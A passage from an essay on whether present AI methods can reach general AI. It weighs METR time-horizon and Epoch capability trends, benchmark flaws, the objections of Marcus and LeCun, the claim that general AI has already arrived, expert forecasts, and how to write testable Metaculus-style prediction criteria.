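Since none of these arguments shows that general AI is impossible, much of the dispute is about existing systems and how fast they are improving. Some people expect the methods behind today's language models to produce general AI within a few years. Others expect those methods to fall short, and a third group thinks general AI is already here. All three groups look at mostly the same systems and scores, so they disagree partly about what the scores mean.

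### The trends that point to general AI

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and then give models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from over a hundred tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which amounts to

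p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists the results up to last spring. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon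 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working year is about 2,000 hours. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and the doubling continues at that pace, the horizon will reach a working year around May 2028. At the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, which METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, it would get there around the end of 2029. People who expect general AI soon find this projection persuasive because, if the trend holds outside software, a system that could carry out year-long projects alone could do much of what office workers do.

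The individual figures are much less certain than the curve suggests. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few for it to fail. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wanted people to take the group's warnings about noise literally. The November update added much longer tasks, though the times humans need for them are estimates. But the trend does not seem to depend on one set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals.

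In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, mostly its own peers. If those people were slow, every horizon is too long. But if they were equally slow on short and long tasks, the doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. Witkin's more serious objection is that a computer scores every task, so the tasks leave out work that calls for judgment, and few of them penalize mistakes or involve scarce resources.

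A second trend comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a says how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link them. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and everything else is relative to these. No point on the scale represents a human.

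The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this ability, Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 points a year. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led with 166 in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and was ahead of Astra on software engineering. The two-point lead is too small to mean much, because the 90% interval for a single model can be five points wide.

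Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both measures mainly use tasks whose answers are easy to check.

The fastest rise has been in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the set exhausted. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath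 problems. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, although Epoch withholds some as a check.

A jump from 5% to 98% in 14 months also partly reflects how people write tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, because the easiest and hardest questions are closer in difficulty than their writers think. A model that can solve one question will soon solve most of them. The jump is still strong evidence against any prediction made in 2025 that language models would stay stuck on such problems.

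Some people expect the trends to steepen because AI now helps to build AI. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises its report. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which shows that perceived speed can increase much more than measured progress.

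This finding is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic had parts of the analysis redacted. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions include the part on what might slow progress down. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

### What the scores leave out

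A good score is evidence of an ability only if the test measures that ability. SWE-bench Verified, for several years the most quoted test of programming ability, turned out to have serious flaws. It contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a hidden test might require a function name that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September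 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describe the results.

Bad tests make a model look worse than it is, and contamination makes it look better. If the 82 bad tests always rejected honest work, a flawless programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 84%. A model that scored much higher would probably have remembered some answers or guessed what the tests checked for.

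The audit undermines any argument that depends on differences between high scores on this benchmark, whether the argument is that progress is rapid or that it has stopped. The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models failed, where bad tests are most likely to turn up, and did not audit the other 362. The audit also does not show that models program badly, since the bad tests rejected correct work.

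An accurate test can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. The best evidence about ordinary work comes from the AI companies' own records. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13% (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, iXBT, 2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

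Succeeding at just under half of tasks that take a few hours is far short of completing a week's work. Naam makes the same comparison at 80% success. The horizon at that rate was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to account for unclear tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that forecasts built on these indexes badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

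Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting hours. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam says that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task times are based on a specialist's speed, adjusting for this could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. OpenAI also warns that employees may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate despite the improvement. The records show that a week-long horizon does not mean an agent can do a week of someone's job, but they do not show that progress is slow.

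AI models have improved less at work that needs judgment than at work a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer thousands of times an hour, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good idea.

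METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested on Epoch's own work, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why present methods might fall short

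The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns within the range of their training examples and are unreliable outside it. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described training a small network to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, and then gave it odd ones. The network got the final digit wrong because nothing in its training had required it to produce a final 1. A person who sees 2 paired with 2 and 4 with 4 will guess that 7 goes with 7.

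Language models no longer fail to copy unfamiliar strings, but Marcus thinks similar failures remain. With Quattrociocchi and colleagues, he cites medical tests in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that doesn't need the information must be getting the answer from somewhere else, perhaps from the way such questions are usually worded.

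Recent results in mathematics make it harder to say that models can't handle anything new. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If mathematicians confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, no one can attribute the result to a memorized answer. But it still wouldn't show whether models can handle novelty in areas where a computer can't check their work.

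Marcus's objection about reliability holds up better. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 4. In METR's formula these figures give k = 1, so the odds of success are the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. Odds of 99 to 1 would then require tasks of about 10 minutes. No one has measured this extrapolated figure, but it shows how a model can complete two days' work half the time and still not be safe to leave alone for an hour. Zvi gives a more everyday example in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he describes OpenAI's newer model as solving extremely hard problems but often failing to work out what the user wanted.

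Reliability has been rising along with other capabilities, though. If h doubles and k stays the same, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time also doubles. The unreliability of today's models is therefore not enough to support Marcus's argument. He also has to show that the errors will stop shrinking, and the trends so far do not show this.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He objects to what the models learn from. In talks he has compared a large model with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, or about as much data as all the text used to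 train a large model. He thinks the child's data teach how objects behave and what actions lead to, knowledge that writers mostly assume their readers already have. He wants to build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensory data.

Children born blind also grow up generally intelligent, so that quantity of visual data can't be necessary. LeCun could fairly answer that they still touch things, move about and learn what happens when they act. His case is strongest for physical skill.

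He has also used a simpler argument about errors. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of 1,000 pieces stays on course only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time, or 37%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their own errors, and better recovery is one of the main reasons that METR's horizons have grown from 4 minutes to a week. That growth fits badly with the rapid failure on long tasks that his argument implies.

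Many researchers shared these doubts when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general AI. The survey came before most of the results described above, so it is weaker evidence of what experts think now. It also left "current approaches" undefined. Someone who expected larger models alone to fail, but larger models with reinforcement learning and software tools to succeed, could reasonably have answered either way.

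Marcus's proposal has the same difficulty. He has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules and variables. Today's agents already write and run programs and check proofs in Lean. If such an agent became generally intelligent, its makers would say that present methods had worked and Marcus could say that they had adopted his, though they would disagree only about what to call the system, not about how it worked.

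### The claim that it is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They argue that people demand more of machines than they ever have of each other. No human is expert in everything or free of mistakes, so general intelligence can't require either. It also can't require a human-like mind, since we would accept that an alien without one could be intelligent. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think language models have now done enough in conversation, examinations and research mathematics to count as intelligent by the same standard.

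Chen and colleagues count success on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, as evidence of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They point out that much weaker programs have reportedly passed such tests. One of them, Eugene Goostman, did so by exploiting conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. They also say that developers now train models directly on benchmarks or on material that closely resembles them, and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly.

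Researchers could test that last point by giving people and models the same problems, changing the details and comparing how much each group's results fall. If the models' results fell no further than people's, the reply would lose its main evidence. If they fell much further, Chen and colleagues would have to say how large a fall would make them stop calling the system general.

Other parts of the exchange are about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues accept that a general intelligence can make strange mistakes, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't, because they think the term has always implied reliability. They cite Legg and Hutter in support, but Legg and Hutter's scale sets no threshold for general intelligence, so an unreliable system just scores lower than a reliable one. More data alone won't settle how much reliability "general" requires, or whether the process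 behind an answer matters.

The claim reached a wider audience in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." As AGI Society pointed out in its review of the evidence, neither gave a definition, test or threshold. Both companies also benefit when people believe the claim. Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

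AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, noting that none of them is generally accepted. One is the employment test of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought a machine of human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain.

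Astra's own scores are uneven. Alongside its near-perfect mark in advanced mathematics, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These percentages don't measure how far Astra is from a human, because people would not score 100% on all of these tests either, but they make it hard to call Astra equally good at everything it was tested on. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian magazine Information Age that ARC-AGI-3, the test on which Astra's supporters most relied, covers "a very specific part of AGI". He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

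Walsh, Brockman and Huang could agree on all of these scores, so Brockman's statement is hard to disprove as it stands. To make it a claim about Astra, he would have to say which human abilities the system can lack and still qualify.

### What forecasters say about "when" and "ever"

Few surveys on when general AI will arrive allow the answer "never". The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to allowing it in a survey of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, defined as a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047.

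Someone who held both median views would give general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of 80%, and an even chance some years later. A newspaper report that "experts expect general AI by 2050" would therefore be wrong. The remaining 20% includes worlds where general AI arrives after 2100, where a disaster or a ban prevents it, and where it exists but the panel can't agree that it does, so it isn't the chance that general AI is impossible.

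In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of researchers, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to consider when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. A year earlier, the combined forecast had put that date at 2060.

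The survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two questions can't have been measuring a settled view among the researchers, so a single date from such a survey deserves little weight.

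The survey also could not have found that general AI will never come. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's few answers, using a type of curve that always rises to 100% eventually. If someone thought there was a 30% chance of "never", the curve would have treated that as a chance of a late arrival.

Forecasters' records give some reason to expect earlier dates than these. In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But that evidence covers only benchmarks, and Naam and others dispute how well benchmarks reflect ordinary work.

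### Results by the end of 2031 that would count against each view

People who expect present methods to succeed have made the easiest prediction to test, because they have published a rate of progress. Even if the length of the tasks models can complete doubles only every seven months, as it did at the old pace, models should complete year-long software projects half the time by about the end of 2029. If no publicly available model can do this by the end of 2031, or if models still fail Epoch's standard for its own employees by then, the trend has broken. Both tests assume that companies keep training larger models, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons. If companies or governments stop such training for years, a missed date will be little evidence against the methods.

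Marcus and LeCun would be wrong if a system built around a language model could do the work of most computer-based occupations, on fresh tasks, making serious errors no more often than qualified people do. They would need to agree beforehand that the system may use ordinary software tools and still count as a product of present methods. LeCun could accept this result and still be right about machines that act in the physical world, so he would do better to name a physical task as well. The partial result most damaging to Marcus's view would be a series of experiments in which small changes to a problem lowered models' scores no more than people's.

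The claim that general AI is already here can be tested on existing models, and a better model later would not support it. Someone could keep a copy of Astra from September 2026 and compare it with adults on a random sample of the mental work that adults do, giving both the same instructions and tools. If Astra did worse than a typical adult on a large part of the sample, Huang's statement would be false on any definition that compares machines with people across such work. He would have to say in advance how large a part. Brockman's prediction, that people may look back on this period as the time when general AI was created, is easier to check. Someone could ask the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2031. If most of its members said that general AI did not yet exist, or named a later system as the first, that would count against him.

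## Choosing the tasks and the pass mark

To decide whether a prediction about general AI has come true, people need a list of things the machine must do. The best-known list is on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* opened in January 2020, and the site now uses the more modest name "weakly general AI" for the same question. A system qualifies if it can do four things:

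- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
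- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Under the terms, one "unified" system has to do all four tasks, each of which is supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. That can't be quite right, since three quarters of students fall short of the SAT pass mark.

### How much of the list systems have met

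According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick wrote on X in February 2026 that AI had met three of the question's four parts. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His post does not settle the question, and all three claims have gaps.

The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. No program ever won that medal. The words "of the type" allow a substitute, but they don't specify how long the conversation must last or how many judges the machine must fool. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that GPT-4.5's result came from five-minute conversations. Nothing in the terms settles whether that is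 long enough.

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The published scores don't support Mollick's claim for GPT-3. OpenAI's 2020 paper reported at most 89.7% on the original schemas and 77.7% on Winogrande, the larger collection that the Metaculus question gives as an example. OpenAI also found 132 of the original schemas in GPT-3's training data, in a different format. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. Later models would probably pass 90%, but companies have largely stopped reporting this test because it no longer separates the best models.

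For the SAT, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. OpenAI did not show that GPT-4 had worked only from images of the pages, or that its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Only the developer could check the second condition, and training data drawn from much of the web very likely contains more than ten. The condition was meant to prevent contamination, but because newer models train on more of the web, a better system can fail it when a worse one would have met it.

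Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because a player has to make a long series of exact moves before earning any points. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including this one. But it couldn't hold a conversation or sit an exam, and it needed billions of frames of play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is only 21.6 million frames.

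The evidence on more general systems is informal. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist made a simpler game of the same kind and gave it to Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser. Operator worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was climbing. It finished the game after the hobbyist told it to keep pressing "up". He concluded that AI now satisfied the original intention of the Atari condition, though Operator struggled with the exact challenge. But his hint replaced an observation the player was supposed to make, and the Metaculus terms don't cover human help.

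Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 24 hours and for $571. The game paused while Astra was thinking. If someone tried Montezuma's Revenge this way, people could disagree about whether it counted as "real-time play". The 100-hour limit seems to count time in the game, which would allow pauses, but pausing removes the need for quick reactions.

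Under the Metaculus terms, a "confident credible statement" from the developers can take the place of a formal test. If people dispute the statement, the question's author and two AI experts vote. But this still requires a developer to be interested enough in a 1984 video game to make the statement.

### Writing a task that stays testable

Naming one particular test is risky because the test may disappear, as the Loebner Prize did, or turn out to be faulty. *AI and Its Consequences* gave an 85% probability that a leading system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The prediction specified a test, a pass mark, a date and a probability, but OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in that benchmark. Because of them, a system may have been unable to reach 90% without remembering or guessing some answers. If so, passing would have been little evidence of programming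 ability.

It is safer to describe a procedure that someone can repeat with new material, such as "programmers choose 50 bugs reported after the model's training ended". The same work also predicted that AI would outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. One way to show this was to get a lower Brier score than sites like Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Forecasting tasks protect well against contamination because training data can't contain the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

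For tasks without this advantage, the terms have to limit what the system may have seen. One prediction about video games, discussed in *Hurtling through 2026*, assumes that the model did not train on guides to the game, nobody tuned it for that game, its harness is a general one, and it gets about as much practice as the human. By 2026 AI agents could play the card game Slay the Spire by themselves. One project's agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, with a harness designed for the game. *Hurtling through 2026* therefore did not count the prediction as refuted.

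That judgment also depended on comparing the machine with a top player after 50 hours. The result might have been different with an average player after the same time. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with the median of about 500 members of the public, which is a lower bar still. Each of these comparisons can be reasonable, but "human level" could mean any of them, so the terms have to specify who the people are, how much practice they get and whether the machine must match the median or the best.

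"Reliably" needs a number too. Suppose qualified people succeed at a task 90% of the time, and the terms require a machine to succeed in 18 of 20 cases. A machine exactly as good as the people would pass only 68% of the time, while a machine that succeeds 75% of the time would pass by luck 9% of the time. More cases can make the test fairer to a good system without making it easier for a mediocre one. With 50 cases and a pass mark of 42, the weaker machine would still pass 9% of the time, but the stronger one would pass 94% of the time.

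### The harder question, and why the dates moved

Metaculus opened a harder question about the "first general AI system" in August 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its terms on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The Turing test now lasts two hours, the judges try to expose the machine, and the participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also answer exam questions in 57 subjects, scoring at least 75% in each and 90% on average, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Finally, it must control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from ordinary instructions. The terms require only that "at least some humans" could do each task.

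This list has problems too. The exam and programming questions have been on the web for years, and a system could do all the mental work and still fail because nobody had connected it to a good enough robot. Other people think the list is too easy. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% for yes, though only seven people had traded. The market's creator will decide the outcome based on whether he feels comfortable calling the winning system general AI.

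The table shows the median date that forecasters gave for each question. The August 2025 dates come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The October 2025 dates come from the page of Anthony (2020), who wrote the easier question. The later dates come from the lists of questions that Metaculus showed in June 2026 and in October.

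| Forecast as of | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The dates had moved much further before 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a median of 2036 for the easier question in February 2021. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* later reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 forecast. Better language models are the obvious explanation for such a large change.

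The easier question's date moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026. This is harder to explain, because AI was improving quickly, and METR's time horizon rose from about 3 hours to at least 16 over roughly the same period. One cause is that no qualifying system appeared in the early part of the forecast. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that one would appear before 9 January 2026. Once that date had passed without one, only later dates remained possible, so the median moved later. A forecaster could have moved from 2027 to 2028 without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

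The criteria seem to have played a part as well. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the easier question's date moved eight months later, while the harder question's date moved four months earlier. Forecasters who thought AI was slowing down should have moved both dates later. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* said he bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. In August 2025, forecasters gave the easier question a 2.3% chance of remaining unfulfilled until about 2200, compared with 1.4% for the harder one. The difference is small and the two groups weren't identical, but it makes more sense if some forecasters suspected that nobody would ever run the easier test.

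Between June and October 2026, the forecast date moved more than nine months earlier for the easier question and 27 months earlier for the harder one. Technology is the best explanation, as OpenAI released Astra in that period. On 26 October, forecasters still put a quarter of their probability for the easier question on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of them may not have updated old forecasts. Others may have thought that a qualifying system already existed. A past date can still be correct, because the question resolves to the date when the developers first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges recognise it later.

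### A list taken from a theory of human abilities

The Metaculus author chose tasks that seemed hard for machines in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human abilities tend to correlate. Aguilera Briones sees this as an advantage because the theory fixes the domains beforehand, so nobody can leave out the ones where a favourite system does badly without openly changing the definition.

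Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain up to 10 points, and 100 points would count as general AI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
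| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes a score of 58% for GPT-5, which dates from before a small revision. Hendrycks and colleagues' table ends with GPT-5, so it has no scores for Astra or any other 2026 model.

They made some of the choices without guidance from the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their domains with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities and notes that they left out the six physical or sensory ones, which include smell, touch and control of movement. Aguilera Briones adds that it is unclear from the definition whether a system only has to perform well when prompted. A system that answers every question correctly but never acts unless asked could get full marks or fail, depending on how people read the definition.

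The equal weights create a problem for anyone using the score in a prediction. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories. The system still earns 9 points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that one unable to retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent. He also objects to testing a system only once, because today's models can imitate a lasting memory by keeping a very long text in their input or looking things up.

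A skeptic who predicted that "no system will score 90% by 2030" would be proved wrong by a system that scored ten points in each of nine domains and zero in one kind of long-term memory. To avoid this, the skeptic could also require a minimum score in every domain, for example 90 points overall and at least 7 in each. GPT-5 would miss that minimum in six of the ten domains, including both kinds of long-term memory.

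### "All of them" or "most of them"

The Metaculus questions require a system to pass every part of the list, while Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores. The choice makes a large difference to the odds. If a system has a chance p of passing each of n tasks, and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least k of them is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from k to n

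where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of n. For a list of four tasks, each with a 90% chance, the chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. For ten tasks at 80% each, the chance of passing all ten is only 11%, but the chance of passing at least eight is 68%. So a forecaster can think a machine will probably pass every single task and still bet heavily against its passing them all.

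In practice, though, the results are rarely independent. Suppose they were perfectly correlated, so that a system passed either all ten tasks or none. The chance of passing would then be 80% for both versions of the list. A skeptic who assumed independence would expect to win the "all ten" bet 89% of the time but would win only 20%.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 70% chance of some broad advance by the deadline. A system has a 95% chance of passing each task if the advance happens and a 45% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance for each task is still 80%, because 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8. But the chance of passing all ten is now 42%, almost four times what it would be if the tasks were independent, while the chance of passing at least eight is 70%, about the same as before. Getting the correlation wrong matters far more when the system must pass every task than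 when it must pass most of them.

Correlation between tasks matters especially for general systems because their abilities have shared causes. Separate programs for chess, translation and driving could succeed or fail for unrelated reasons, but a better general model is usually better at many tasks at once. Epoch's index relies on this pattern to predict a model's scores on many benchmarks from one number. If general AI is possible by the deadline, the advance that produces it will probably improve performance on most of the listed tasks together.

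If a test requires an AI to pass every task on a list, the AI can fail for reasons that have little to do with general ability, such as a discontinued contest, a missing robot or a game that nobody bothers to try. Each added task makes the skeptic more likely to win for such a reason. The ten tasks in Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet raise the same issue.

### A task clause for the end of 2030

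A skeptic might accept that general AI is possible but doubt that it will arrive by the end of 2030. The skeptic's prediction could begin with this clause.

> No AI system available to the public on or before 31 December 2030 will pass five or more of the six tasks below. For each task, an independent group writes 50 new cases after the developer has stopped changing the system, and keeps them private. Two people who regularly do that kind of work try each case, with the same tools and time limit as the system, and the limit is never more than four hours. The group chooses cases so that people succeed in about 90% of attempts. The system passes the task if it succeeds in at least 42 of the 50 cases, with one attempt at each and no human help. Graders do not know whether a person or a machine did the work. Each developer may enter one system a year. If nobody has run the test by the deadline,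 either side may pay for it during 2031, using a system that was public in time, and if neither does, nobody wins.

| Task | What counts as success in one case |
|---|---|
| Learn a small computer game written for the test | Reaching the last level in two hours, with the game running at normal speed |
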